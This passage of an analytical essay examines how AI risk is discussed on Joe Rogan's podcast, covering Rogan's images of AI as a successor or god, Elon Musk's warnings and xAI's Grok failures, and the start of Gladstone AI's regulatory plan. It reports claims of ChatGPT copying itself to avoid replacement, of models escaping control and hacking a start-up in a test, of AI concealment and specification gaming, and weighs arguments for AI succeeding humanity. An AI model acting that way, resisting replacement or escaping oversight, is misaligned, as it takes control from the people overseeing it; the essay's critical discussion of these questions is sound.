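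This depends on what an early release costs the company. If a dangerous product brings lawsuits or drives customers away, waiting may be better even when a rival releases first. Laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause, or a mandatory testing period for all of them, would also give companies more reason to wait. The accelerationists' argument for learning through use is a reason not to wait, but only when people can survive the product's faults.

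### Errors and room for argument

An opinion columnist in The Irish Times (2025) writes that videos of men talking on podcasts contain some of the dumbest and most objectionable material they have ever come across, citing a clip in which Rogan suggests that Jesus might return as an AI. A clip is a poor basis for judging a three-hour conversation, but many people see only the clips, and the full interviews also contain claims that nobody checks.

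Rogan told Yampolskiy that a version of ChatGPT facing replacement had copied itself to other servers and left messages for its future self. Yampolskiy did not ask where or under what conditions this had happened, and said only that researchers had predicted such things decades ago. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence on self-copying was still thin a year later. Later in the interview, Yampolskiy said that surveys of machine-learning experts put p(doom) at 30 percent. Rogan did not ask which surveys he meant, but asked him to describe the worst case.

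Yet Yampolskiy corrected Rogan several times in the same interview. When Rogan wondered whether AI was already sentient, Yampolskiy said that safety researchers worry about what a system can do, and that consciousness is a separate question. When Rogan raised reports that quantum computers might be in contact with other universes, Yampolskiy said that most such theories cannot be tested and that the machines had so far solved only very narrow problems. Rogan accepted this, saying that such articles are designed "to lure people like me in". A well-informed guest can therefore correct some mistakes, but is less likely to correct those that support the guest's own case.

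Rogan defended open argument while discussing censorship in the Masad episode. He said that people should be able to hear others say things that are wrong, and that those who disagree should produce better arguments. He called this "a slow process of understanding". The show's length gave Masad time to explain why a method that works for Go may fail for literature, which would be hard to do in a five-minute television interview. But because Rogan interviews one guest at a time, the better argument may never come, or may come in another episode that some listeners won't play. Rogan could have made up for some of this by putting Masad's argument to Yampolskiy, who said that he pleads with the optimists he debates to "come up with better arguments".

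## Rogan's own picture of AI as a new life form, a successor and a god

Rogan asked Masad and Yampolskiy for opposite things, but he also has his own account of AI, which he brings up with all sorts of guests. In his account, people are an intermediate stage who build machines without understanding why. The machines become greater than their makers, who then disappear or merge with them. He describes this with several images that don't all imply the same thing.

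### The caterpillar, the god and the egg

Rogan gave one of the fullest versions of this idea to Michael P. Masters, a biological anthropologist. Rogan compared humanity to an "electronic caterpillar", spinning a cocoon with no idea that a butterfly will come out of it. He said people want newer phones, faster cars and bigger houses, so companies keep making better products until someone builds an AI that can improve itself and progress moves beyond human control. He conceded that people may be building "a prison of our own design", according to Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan*, a report on a martial arts site. But he blamed nobody, since curious primates with free hands may be doing what they are wired to do.

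In the same conversation, he said it was "our task" to create an "artificial God". He had already told the political commentator Tucker Carlson in April 2024 that only humans think humans are important, and that AI could become "God" and evolve until it knew more or less everything. Carlson replied that whatever is bad for people should be "murdered", and that nobody need feel bad about murdering an AI because it isn't alive, according to Biles (2024), in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*. But Bob Lazar, known for claiming that he once worked on alien spacecraft, agreed when Rogan said "we're making a digital god", as Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan on AI* reports.

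Rogan gave the best-known version of this idea in November 2025, as a guest on the podcast American Alchemy. The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* reports that he said Jesus was born of a virgin mother, asked what could be more virgin than a computer, and suggested that Jesus could return as an AI. In a longer quotation in The Irish Times' *You don’t think Jesus Christ could return as AI?*, he adds that such an AI would read people's minds, love them, and not care if they killed it, because it would go back to God. The podcast's host, Jesse Michels, criticized the idea, according to Blaze Media's *Joe Rogan stuns podcast host with wild new theory about Jesus*. It is hard to tell how serious Rogan was, though his interest in Christianity seems real. ChurchLeaders' *Joe Rogan on Origin of Universe* reports that he has said "Jesus makes more sense" than the Big Bang.

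In autumn 2026 Rogan told Sam Tallent that "digital life" would displace humans as apex predator within ten years. In support, he said several technology insiders had warned him that AI could deceive people. According to Lebanon24, he also said that the mathematician Eric Weinstein had declared mathematics broken after AI solved supposedly impossible equations in seconds. If true, these claims would be reasons to think AI is capable and perhaps dangerous, but not that it is alive, because a program can solve an equation without growing, reproducing or feeling anything.

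That November he told Bob Gymlan, who makes YouTube videos about Bigfoot and other mysteries, that the new life form was "rattling at the crib". He then compared AI to the dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park*, the 1993 film about cloned dinosaurs, and said it was poking its head through the egg, RadarOnline reported.

Rogan sometimes expects humans to merge with technology rather than be replaced by it. In the Lazar episode, he thought it "much more likely that we integrate", according to Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan Agrees Female Robots Could Lead To The Decline*. He also suggested that people would do so willingly, because companies would offer them artificial partners like the robot in the film *Ex Machina*. Some kind of human would still exist after a merger, which might not be true if AI became a new apex predator.

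### Where the images come from

One of Rogan's sources is the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, who wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964), "Man becomes, as it were, the sex organs of the machine world". McLuhan meant that machines need people to produce better machines, just as flowers need bees to carry their pollen. People get wealth from machines in return, much as bees get nectar from flowers. The comparison fits Rogan's remarks about phones and cars well, but it does not imply that machines will replace people, since bees and flowers have lived together for millions of years. Rogan adds the idea of a machine that no longer needs people to produce a better one.

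He has a related theory that ideas themselves are alive. In a 2020 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Joe Rogan*, he told Fridman that an idea for an invention, such as a toaster, enters someone's head, the person builds it, and the idea then exists in physical form. The theory resembles the biologist Richard Dawkins's account of memes, ideas that spread from mind to mind somewhat as genes spread through a population, though Rogan described it as his own. He also told Fridman that he was not claiming any magic was involved and that ordinary creativity might explain invention, but he was much less cautious with Tallent six years later.

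Guests have encouraged him. The neuroscientist Andrew Gallimore argued on the show that humans may exist only as biological stepping stones to artificial superintelligence, according to Rude Vulture's *JRE Guest Andrew Gallimore Suggests Declining Fertility, Microplastics, and Rise of AI*. People who build AI also commonly use religious language. According to The Irish Times, Elon Musk has spoken of a "digital God", and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, has called AI's capacities "godlike".

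Scholars of religion noticed this pattern long before ChatGPT. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil, later a guest of Rogan's, with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings. In both he found a flawed present, a perfect world to come, and new bodies for the people who enter it. In the modern books, people get these bodies by moving their minds into machines. Rogan's story lacks much of this comfort. His butterfly is a superior being, but he rarely says that anyone now living will share its life, except when he talks about merging with machines.

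The Irish Times columnist makes the more practical objection that a corporation would own this returning Christ. A system that reads minds and inspires devotion would give its owner enormous power over believers. On this reading, Rogan's remark describes the danger of a company using AI to control people, though he presented it as a hopeful possibility.

### From description to verdict

Together the images form an argument, though Rogan does not set it out in steps. The argument is that technology improves without end and a mind need not be biological, so it is natural for machines to replace people, and therefore nobody can stop it, or nobody should. This moves from a description of how things are to a judgment about what people ought to accept.

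In his case for endless improvement, Rogan is right that shoppers reward better products, but they reward products that serve them, and few would pay extra for a machine that ignores its owner. Some technologies also stop advancing. Concorde last carried passengers in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. A defender of Rogan's view could answer that there was little money in either, while better AI could bring an advantage in almost every industry and in war. That is a good answer, but it makes the outcome depend on incentives, which governments can alter, rather than on a general law that technology always advances.

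The second premise is easier to grant. Brains are physical, and many philosophers and computer scientists see no reason why only living tissue could support thought. But this shows at most that a machine mind is possible, not that anyone will build one or that it would take over.

The rest of Rogan's argument depends mostly on the word "natural." In evolution, older forms of life don't have to make way for better ones. Bacteria were here billions of years before people and still vastly outnumber them. The caterpillar comparison is misleading in another way, because a caterpillar and its butterfly are the same animal, whereas a person displaced by a machine does not become the machine. By describing replacement as metamorphosis, Rogan makes a possible extinction sound like growing up. His *Jurassic Park* comparison almost reverses the film's lesson, since the company chose to hatch the dinosaurs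 and could have decided not to.

Even if it were natural for AI to replace people, it might still be bad. Smallpox was natural, and people eradicated it. Rogan told Carlson that only humans think humans matter, but this does not support replacing them either. A universe indifferent to people would be equally indifferent to their successors, so its indifference is no reason to prefer the machines. Carlson judged AI by its effects on people, and that standard does not depend on people mattering to the universe. Biles asks why anyone would want AI to be the next step in evolution, which Rogan's images do not explain.

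Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training software by reward), defended a stronger version of the successor view on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025. He argued that no single authority runs the world or could make everyone agree on a course, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession by AI, or by people enhanced by AI, is close to inevitable.

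Sutton's argument depends on whether rivals can agree to limits and whether intelligence reliably brings power, not on the caterpillar metaphor. Governments did agree in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world authority to make them. But they had substitutes for those chemicals, and nobody expected a military advantage from keeping them. An agreement on AI would be much harder to reach and to police, but not impossible. Intelligence does not always bring power either, since intelligent people often work for less intelligent ones who own the company or command the army. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and its owner would be far wider. That gap is also why people who fear losing control want limits before anyone builds a superintelligence.

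A defender may also argue that stopping AI would be wrong even if people could do it. On this view, moral worth depends on the capacity for a good life, regardless of species. If machines could have richer and happier lives than people, preferring humans would be a prejudice. This is the most serious moral case for a successor, but it requires the machines to have experiences, because a civilization of brilliant machines that felt nothing would contain no happiness. It also leaves open whether machines must replace people, since people could welcome new minds without agreeing to be replaced.

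### Whether the machine is alive

The moral case therefore depends on consciousness, which Rogan tends to confuse with life and with ability. Life usually means growth, metabolism, reproduction and the like. Consciousness means having subjective experience, such as feeling pain. Ability is what a system can do. A bacterium is alive but probably feels nothing, and a chess program can play brilliantly without being alive.

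On the health entrepreneur Gary Brecka's podcast, Rogan said that once AI becomes sentient it will be able "to make better versions of itself", according to Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan is scared by the very idea of sentient AI*. But designing a better model takes skill at programming and research, and nobody has shown that it requires sentience. The Irish Times columnist makes a similar mistake by defining superintelligence as "fully sentient", then dismisses it as hardly more plausible than the second coming. A machine could outperform people without having an inner life, and Yampolskiy had already explained that distinction to Rogan.

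Rogan told Lazar that some engineers already believe Claude and similar models are sentient. Researchers have no accepted test for sentience. One approach, used in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Butlin, Long and colleagues, is to list the features that each leading scientific theory of human consciousness requires. One theory, for example, requires a central "workspace" that makes selected information available to the whole system at once. The paper examines AI systems for these features and concludes that none was a strong candidate for consciousness, but it finds no obvious technical barrier to building one that has them. It assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware.

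The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes that assumption in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025). He argues, without claiming proof, that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism that must keep regulating its own body to survive. If so, Carlson's offhand remark that AI isn't alive is more relevant than it sounded, and improving chatbots would not bring us closer to a conscious machine.

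Asking a chatbot whether it feels anything is not much help, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Claude's developer Anthropic, tried a more direct method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a concept, added it while the model was doing something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This suggests a limited and unreliable ability to report on its own internal states. Lindsey did not take it as proof of consciousness, since a system might monitor itself without feeling anything. Rogan goes well beyond this research when he says AI *is* a life form, but the research doesn't justify certainty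 that AI feels nothing either.

A sizable minority of the public already sides with Rogan. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues report US surveys in which one in five adults in 2023 believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median respondent expected sentient AI within five years. The surveys predate the far more capable models of 2026, and public belief is weak evidence of whether AI is sentient.

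### Nervous but not scared

Rogan sometimes reasons that if AI is the next stage of evolution, regulating it seems pointless. According to TSN, a Ukrainian news service, he told Tallent that it was too late to stop AI and urged people to become more self-reliant and grow their own food. Growing food might help a family through a long power cut, but it would do little against an AI with absolute control over humanity.

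He was calmer with Gymlan. "I'm nervous, but I'm not scared," he said, adding that he didn't feel he had to take his children and hide in the mountains. He expected AI to resemble the many things that have frightened people throughout history, and thought "we're going to be okay." Yet in late September he had told Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble," as indy100 reported. The two remarks may just reflect different moods. They may also be consistent if "okay" means that some form of intelligent life will carry on, which might not include humans.

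Past survival is also less reassuring than it sounds. People can look back only on disasters that someone survived, so the record could not contain a case of human extinction even if the risk had often been high. They also got through some of those dangers, such as damage to the ozone layer, because they acted, and "We'll get through it" can be an excuse for not acting.

Rogan is not consistently fatalistic. *Joe Rogan on AI safety* reports that in 2025 he was appalled by a proposal to outlaw AI regulation for ten years, which would be odd if he thought rules were useless. He also uses images that leave more room for action. Calf Kicker's *Joe Rogan Says AI Could Make Humans Obsolete* reports that in February 2026 he told Evan Hafer, the head of a coffee company, about an article comparing the moment to the early days of COVID-19, when people had heard of a virus in China but few understood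 what was coming. Preparing for a pandemic is widely seen as worthwhile, even though a pandemic is also a natural event.

The public also does not seem to treat digital minds as a reason to give up. In the same 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 percent supported a ban on sentient AI. The survey did not test Rogan's images, and the people who thought AI was already sentient may not be the ones who wanted the bans. But a listener who hears that a new life form is about to emerge can as easily conclude that someone should stop it as that nothing can be done.

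## Elon Musk's warnings from 2018 to 2025

Elon Musk had spent years asking officials to slow AI down before he first appeared on the show, in episode #1169 on September 7, 2018. Rogan brought up the danger 13 minutes into the conversation, according to Futurism's *The Most Far-Out Statements From Elon Musk's Wide-Ranging Interview With Joe Rogan*. Rogan said he had not thought about it until an earlier guest, the author Sam Harris, terrified him. Musk also drank whiskey and smoked marijuana on camera, and TimesLIVE's *Don't blame the dagga* complained that his comments "got lost in the smoke".

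Over the next seven years, Musk kept predicting that nobody would control advanced AI, but his explanation of what would make it dangerous changed, as did what he wanted people to do about it.

### Fatalism in 2018

Musk told Rogan that he worried less about AI than he once had because he had become more fatalistic. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he said AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control", but that this was "not necessarily bad". Before then, he expected people to use AI as a weapon against each other, which he thought was the most likely danger on the way to more serious AI.

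Musk had become fatalistic because nobody acted on his warnings. He said he had spoken to Barack Obama, to Congress and to a meeting of all 50 state governors. Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* that Musk later said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with then-President Obama to encourage AI regulation, not to promote his companies.

Musk told Rogan that ordinary regulation would be too slow for AI. In the usual process, a new technology kills or injures people, the public protests, officials investigate, a committee meets, and rules follow years later. Carmakers fought seat belt requirements for more than a decade, he said, despite overwhelming evidence for seat belts. A country can survive that delay with cars, but Musk thought that by the time the danger from AI was obvious, it would be too late. He had therefore proposed a government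 committee that would first learn what companies were doing and then suggest rules.

Rogan did not want the government in charge. "I want you to handle this," he told Musk, who replied that he had no power to regulate other companies. Rogan then suggested that companies could make an agreement, like the ones against dumping toxic waste in the ocean. But those agreements are treaties and laws, which companies obey partly because governments can punish violations.

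If AI was certain to escape control, as Musk said, a committee could not have prevented it. The committee might still have delayed the escape or influenced what the AI would value. In later appearances, Musk talked mostly about values.

Musk also called humanity "the biological bootloader for AI", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Rogan had just said that people seem to build technology by instinct, as ants build an anthill. Each man encouraged the other to see humanity this way, and Rogan still describes it in these terms.

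### Merging with machines

In 2018, Musk's answer to the danger of AI was for people to merge with it. He told Rogan that this was probably the best scenario for people, and that it was the purpose of Neuralink, his brain implant company.

In Musk's model of the brain, the limbic system produces drives and emotions, and the cortex does the thinking, mostly to satisfy those drives. People like having both, and Musk wanted AI to become a third layer that serves the other two. He thought anyone with a phone already has a crude version, since a phone stores information perfectly and can look up almost anything. But people send information to it slowly, through their thumbs. Musk called this connection a "tiny straw" and wanted to make it a "giant river". He argued that with a fast enough connection, the AI would not separate from the person, and that if billions of people had one, the future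 would reflect "the sum of human will".

This argument treats a conflict of goals as a problem of connection speed. The cortex and the limbic system have a common interest because they share a body and die together, and a faster connection to an AI cannot create that. Influence would also travel in both directions, so a capable AI, or the company running it, could change what its user wants. A defender could reply that people would only need to contribute their desires, since the cortex already does most of the thinking for the limbic system. But this requires an AI with no conflicting aims of its own, which means someone must already have solved alignment.

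Timing is also a problem. In 2018 Musk expected Neuralink to have something interesting to announce within a few months. The company first put an implant in a person in January 2024. In February 2025 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by about 2029 or 2030, which would leave only a few years to connect billions of people.

### A referee for AI companies

Musk made a more detailed proposal for regulation in an episode described in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a federal agency for AI, like the Federal Aviation Administration or the Food and Drug Administration. The article is undated, but it gives the length of the conversation as three and a half hours, which suggests the episode was #1609 in February 2021. Musk had already proposed something similar in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon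 Musk*.

Rogan doubted that a government agency could do the job. Musk said he did not want the government to do much, but that it should be "the referee on the field". He accepted that companies sometimes capture their regulators, which accelerationists cite as an argument against regulation, but he argued that the industry should not regulate itself because an industry body would be even easier to capture. Without an outside authority, he said, "the inmates are running the asylum". Rogan also worried that regulation would come too late. Musk replied that an agency would not remove the risk but would do more good than harm.

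Musk explained why companies need a referee by describing a firm close to bankruptcy. The firm cuts one corner, expecting to get away with it, and somebody dies. He then returned to how long carmakers had fought seat belts.

Later in the same conversation, Musk said that advanced airbags might have made seat belts unnecessary, and that an unbelted child sitting in a bad position would be "probably still fine". His remark illustrates why carmakers should not be the only judges of their own cars. Safety authorities say that airbags are designed to work with seat belts, and an airbag can injure an unbelted passenger who is too close when it opens.

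The comparison with aircraft and medicines has limits. Aviation investigators can examine a wreck and find the part that failed, and the FDA can compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether people could control a superintelligence, and they might not be able to investigate after a failure. An agency could still be useful, though. Musk suggested that it could at least "report back to the public" on what it found inside the companies.

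### From uncontrollable AI to "woke" AI

Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. By October 31 of that year, he had a political explanation for the danger of AI. In Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023), he tells Rogan that developers might implicitly train an AI on the values he blamed for the decline of downtown San Francisco, and that such an AI might decide that humanity should die out.

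Musk's example was Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who thinks the world would be better without people. Musk imagined an AI that agreed with Knight and decided to "engineer that outcome". But Knight's movement asks people to stop having children, not to kill anyone. An AI with Knight's goal and none of his scruples would be dangerous, but Musk offered little evidence that developers were building one. He said ChatGPT was "pretty woke" and cited two of its poems, which were kinder to Joe Biden than to Donald Trump. Rogan called this "a little sketchy". The poems may show political bias, but that doesn't imply a goal of human extinction.

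Musk still asked for regulatory oversight and said that AI might be more dangerous than a nuclear bomb. The next day he attended the AI Safety Summit in England. But he now attributed the worst outcome to his competitors' politics, whereas in 2018 he had presented loss of control as a problem for anyone who built advanced AI.

Musk returned in episode #2223 on November 4, 2024, the day Rogan endorsed Trump. *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* (2024) lists both old and new themes: Neuralink's human trials, merging with AI, the creation of xAI's chatbot Grok, and political censorship by technology companies.

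In #2281, on February 28, 2025, Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and said there was "only 20 percent chance of annihilation", with nothing in between. Both Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281 (2025)* and Sportskeeda report the figure. The FAA, his model for a regulator, would ground an aircraft over a far smaller chance of a fatal crash. Musk gave no deadline and did not explain how he arrived at the estimate.

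In the same episode he described two ways that "woke" AI could go wrong. In the first, developers teach an AI that nothing is worse than misgendering (referring to someone as the wrong gender), and the AI kills everyone to guarantee that nobody is misgendered. This is specification gaming, as with the student who copies homework to earn a reward. The political content is incidental, since an AI taught that nothing is worse than cancer could reach the same solution. In the second, a "woke nanny AI" with unlimited power executes people who break its rules. The fear here is of AI controlling people, and an all-powerful AI with conservative rules would be just as oppressive.

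Musk gave the longest version of the argument in episode #2404, in October 2025. He also warned there that AI would rapidly eliminate desk jobs, according to the OECD's *Elon Musk Warns of Rapid AI-Driven Job Displacement* (2025). When Rogan asked about someone gaining control of a superintelligence, Musk answered that nobody would, just as chimpanzees don't control humans, but that the values developers gave it still mattered. His remarks appear in Speak's *#2404*, a machine transcript.

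His main example was Google's Gemini, which had drawn the American founding fathers as a group of diverse women. Google suspended the feature in 2024 and apologized. Musk explained reasonably well how this could happen. A model first learns from huge amounts of internet text. Human reviewers then mark its answers as good or bad, and further training adjusts the model toward the answers they mark as good. If they reward diversity in every picture, the model will draw diverse founding fathers. Musk said he had called Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him that a different team at Google had made the change.

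Musk then gave a weaker example, describing a study in which ChatGPT treated a white man from Germany as 20 times less valuable than a black man from Nigeria, and only Grok valued lives equally. He did not name the researcher or explain the method, and Rogan did not ask. "That's clearly something that's been programmed into it," Rogan said. Musk agreed, but then attributed much of the bias to internet text, which would mean nobody had to program it deliberately.

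### Whether a truth-seeking AI would be safe

Musk told Rogan that the most important thing for AI safety was to make AI "maximally truth-seeking". He had made a similar case when he launched xAI in 2023. He has argued that a truth-seeking AI will be curious and find humanity interesting, and will therefore not wipe humanity out. He has also argued that forcing an AI to believe falsehoods can "drive AI crazy", which would be disastrous if the AI were powerful.

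The argument from curiosity works only if anyone who finds something interesting will protect it. But an entomologist may kill a beetle to study it. A curious superintelligence might experiment on people, keep a few of them in captivity, or decide that it had learned enough from their records. It might also find something else more interesting and want the space people occupy.

The argument from false beliefs is right that delusions can be dangerous, but accurate beliefs do not make anyone kind. Knowledge helps an agent achieve its aims whatever they are, as chemistry helps a poisoner, so greater accuracy would make a hostile AI more dangerous.

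Musk's conclusion also assumes that an AI that understood the world well enough would come to care about people. Some philosophers might support this by arguing that moral facts exist, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, and that anyone who truly understands what is right will want to do it. The last step is especially doubtful, because people often do things they believe are wrong.

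Musk's own examples also show that truth is not enough. Gemini's images of the founding fathers were factually wrong, but the problem with an AI that considers misgendering worse than nuclear war is its terrible priorities. When Musk praised Grok for valuing lives equally, he was praising a moral principle. His misgendering scenario also counts against truth-seeking as a goal. People say false things every day, so an AI told that nothing is worse than a falsehood would have the same reason to get rid of them.

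A more modest defense of Musk's idea is that honest AI is easier to supervise. Training a model to say things that contradict its own information may teach it to hide what it knows, and Bengio and colleagues say an AI would need concealment, among other abilities, to escape control. This is a good reason to want AI that tells the truth, but Musk usually describes AI that seeks the truth, and an AI can do that for its own use while still lying to people.

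The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni also objected that models can't be curious because they aren't sentient, according to the Chinook Observer. But programmers can reward software for exploring what it does not yet know, whether or not it feels anything. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the White House's AI Bill of Rights, said in 2023 that there was "no science" in existential risk and that policy should address present harms such as discrimination. Researchers have since run experiments on loss of control, though Uuk and colleagues found serious flaws in them. A government can also regulate both discrimination and dangerous AI.

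Musk has since described a broader goal. On a podcast for the magazine Tablet on December 1, 2026, he said he wanted "pro-human" digital intelligence that would help people flourish, according to Gândul's Romanian report *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu*. This goal adds the concern for people that truth-seeking lacks, but it leaves open how to build that concern into a machine, which is the original problem of alignment.

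### Grok's failures

Grok is the best available test of whether Musk can make AI behave as he wants. He told Rogan that it had taken an "immense amount of effort" to get Grok past the nonsense on the internet. xAI has to decide what counts as nonsense, so its judgment shapes the training much as Google's did.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said a code update had introduced instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. A few months earlier, Musk had told Rogan that Grok aimed for the truth "even if that truth is politically incorrect".

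The day after the Hitler posts, Musk introduced Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world, better than almost all graduate students in every subject, according to Fortune (2025). Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to turn photographs of women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images. xAI restricted the feature after governments began investigating.

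xAI repeatedly failed to predict how small changes would affect Grok, even when it could correct the result within days. These failures don't show that Grok would try to kill anyone, but Musk's argument about superintelligence depends on a developer being able to choose an AI's values and have them last after people can no longer correct them.

xAI's safety practices have also drawn criticism. The company released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a major model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check whether the report existed. xAI published one the following month. In early 2026, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* called Musk's ideas about alignment confused and discussed reports that xAI no longer had a safety team. Musk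 replied that safety was everyone's job. That can be a healthy attitude, but employees under pressure to launch a product may need a colleague whose job is to stop them. Musk had made much the same point about companies that cut corners when he argued for a regulator.

### A competitor's warnings

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and told Rogan he had wanted "the opposite of Google", which he thought was not giving enough attention to safety. He left after a power struggle with Sam Altman. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI more advanced than OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Mollman, the Financial Times reported weeks later that he was planning a rival company. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up with the leader.

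The suspicious reading is that Musk uses alarm against his competitors. In the year he founded xAI, he began describing other companies' AI as the threat and his own as the remedy. He has also used the show to promote Grok. Sportskeeda's *Joe Rogan and Elon Musk start off JRE episode having a laugh* describes how the February 2025 episode began with the two men playing with Grok's "unhinged" mode. In the opening minutes of the October episode, Musk cast suspicion on Altman over the death of a former OpenAI employee, though he said he did not know whether Altman was guilty. San Francisco's medical examiner had ruled the death a suicide. Neither Musk nor Rogan mentioned during that exchange that Musk ran a competing company and was suing OpenAI.

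On the sympathetic reading, Musk tried to stop a race, failed, and joined it in the hope of influencing the result. His warnings began years before he had an AI company to promote. In a prisoner's dilemma, a person can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. Perhaps the best evidence of his sincerity is his public support in August 2024 for SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed the bill, which would also have applied to Musk's company, xAI.

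Both readings may be partly true, since Musk could believe his warnings and also profit from them, but they lead to different expectations. If he joined the race only to make it safer, he should be at least as careful as his competitors, and xAI's record on Grok 4 counts against that. He should also support rules that bind his own company. He did so for years, but by 2026 his position had softened.

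Musk does not appear to have been on Rogan's show in 2026. *Elon Musk*, from a podcast feed called JRE Archived Research Series, is advertised as "the most anticipated interview of 2026", but the recording is #2223 from 2024. He gave an interview to The Economist in July, and the day after he recorded it, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped control during a security test and hacked a start-up, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). Musk expected AI to exceed humanity's combined intelligence in about five years and doubted that people would still be in control in ten. According to Népszava's Hungarian report *Elon Musk*, he did not withdraw his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, but said that people probably should not press a stop button even if one existed. In August, Landymore's *Elon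 Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (2026) criticized his explanation of why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did.

Musk's new proposal was for competing companies to examine each other's most advanced models for a week or two before release. According to a summary in *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), he thought rivalry would keep the reviewers honest and that their findings could signal when the government needed to step in. Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's products, but they also have reasons to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on each other so that everyone can release on time. A week or two may be too short to find a problem that the developer missed over several months. Unless the government can enforce the result, the companies are still judging themselves, which Musk had told Rogan was the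 arrangement most open to capture.

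## Gladstone AI and the national security argument

Musk wanted a referee for AI companies but gave few details of its powers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, had just written a detailed plan for one when they first came on Rogan's show in May 2024 (#2156). They wanted the US government to decide who may train the most powerful models. When they returned in April 2025 (#2311), they talked much more about keeping China from getting those models.

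Jeremie is the firm's chief executive and Edouard its chief technology officer. Jeremie studied the foundations of quantum mechanics in graduate school before dropping out. Both brothers spent years in start-ups. In 2022 Gladstone was a four-person firm, about a year old, that wrote reports on AI safety and briefed officials, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. It later published a guide to AI policy for Congress. In the press release, Gladstone quoted Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said the team had prepared the department for generative AI well before ChatGPT.

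Gladstone briefs officials on AI danger, so it benefits when they worry about it. The brothers' plan recommends more education and training for the government, which is close to what Gladstone sells. Bunnell's account is some evidence that the brothers were worried before there was much of a market for such briefings, though it comes from the firm's own publicity.

### The plan for the State Department

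The State Department commissioned the work in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, according to Gladstone's account in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. Time magazine, citing public records, put the contract at $250,000. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the results of 13 months of research and conversations with more than 200 people. According to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, they included researchers and executives at leading AI companies, cybersecurity experts, and national security officials from several countries.

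According to a disclaimer on the report's first page, the authors are responsible for its contents, and their views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Listeners can easily miss that the government paid for the warning but did not adopt it.

Gladstone AI warned in its report that people would use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers could lose control of it. News reports said the company had found an "extinction-level" threat. This fairly describes its worst case, since its definition of catastrophic risks extends to human extinction. But the executive summary gives no probability of extinction, and the company calls the degree of risk "highly uncertain".

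Under Gladstone AI's plan, the executive branch would take the first steps within one to three years. It would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers, and control exports of chips and other supplies. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and grant licenses, and would make developers liable under civil and criminal law. Finally, the US would seek safeguards in international law and an International AI Agency to verify that countries followed them. Like Musk, Gladstone AI thought ordinary lawmaking was too slow for AI, so it intended the early controls to allow time to set up the permanent ones.

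### Limits on computing power

A licensing agency needs a way to pick out dangerous models before anyone trains them. The Gladstone report uses training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, and how long they run. Compute is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a developer knows the figure in advance, and a huge cluster of chips is hard to hide.

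The plan illustrates this with four tiers. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, went through the numbers and suggested looser ones.

| Tier | Starts at, in the plan's example | What the developer faces | Starts at, in Mowshowitz's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No minimum | No special rules | No minimum |
| 2 | 10²³ calculations | A test of the model's abilities | 10²⁴ |
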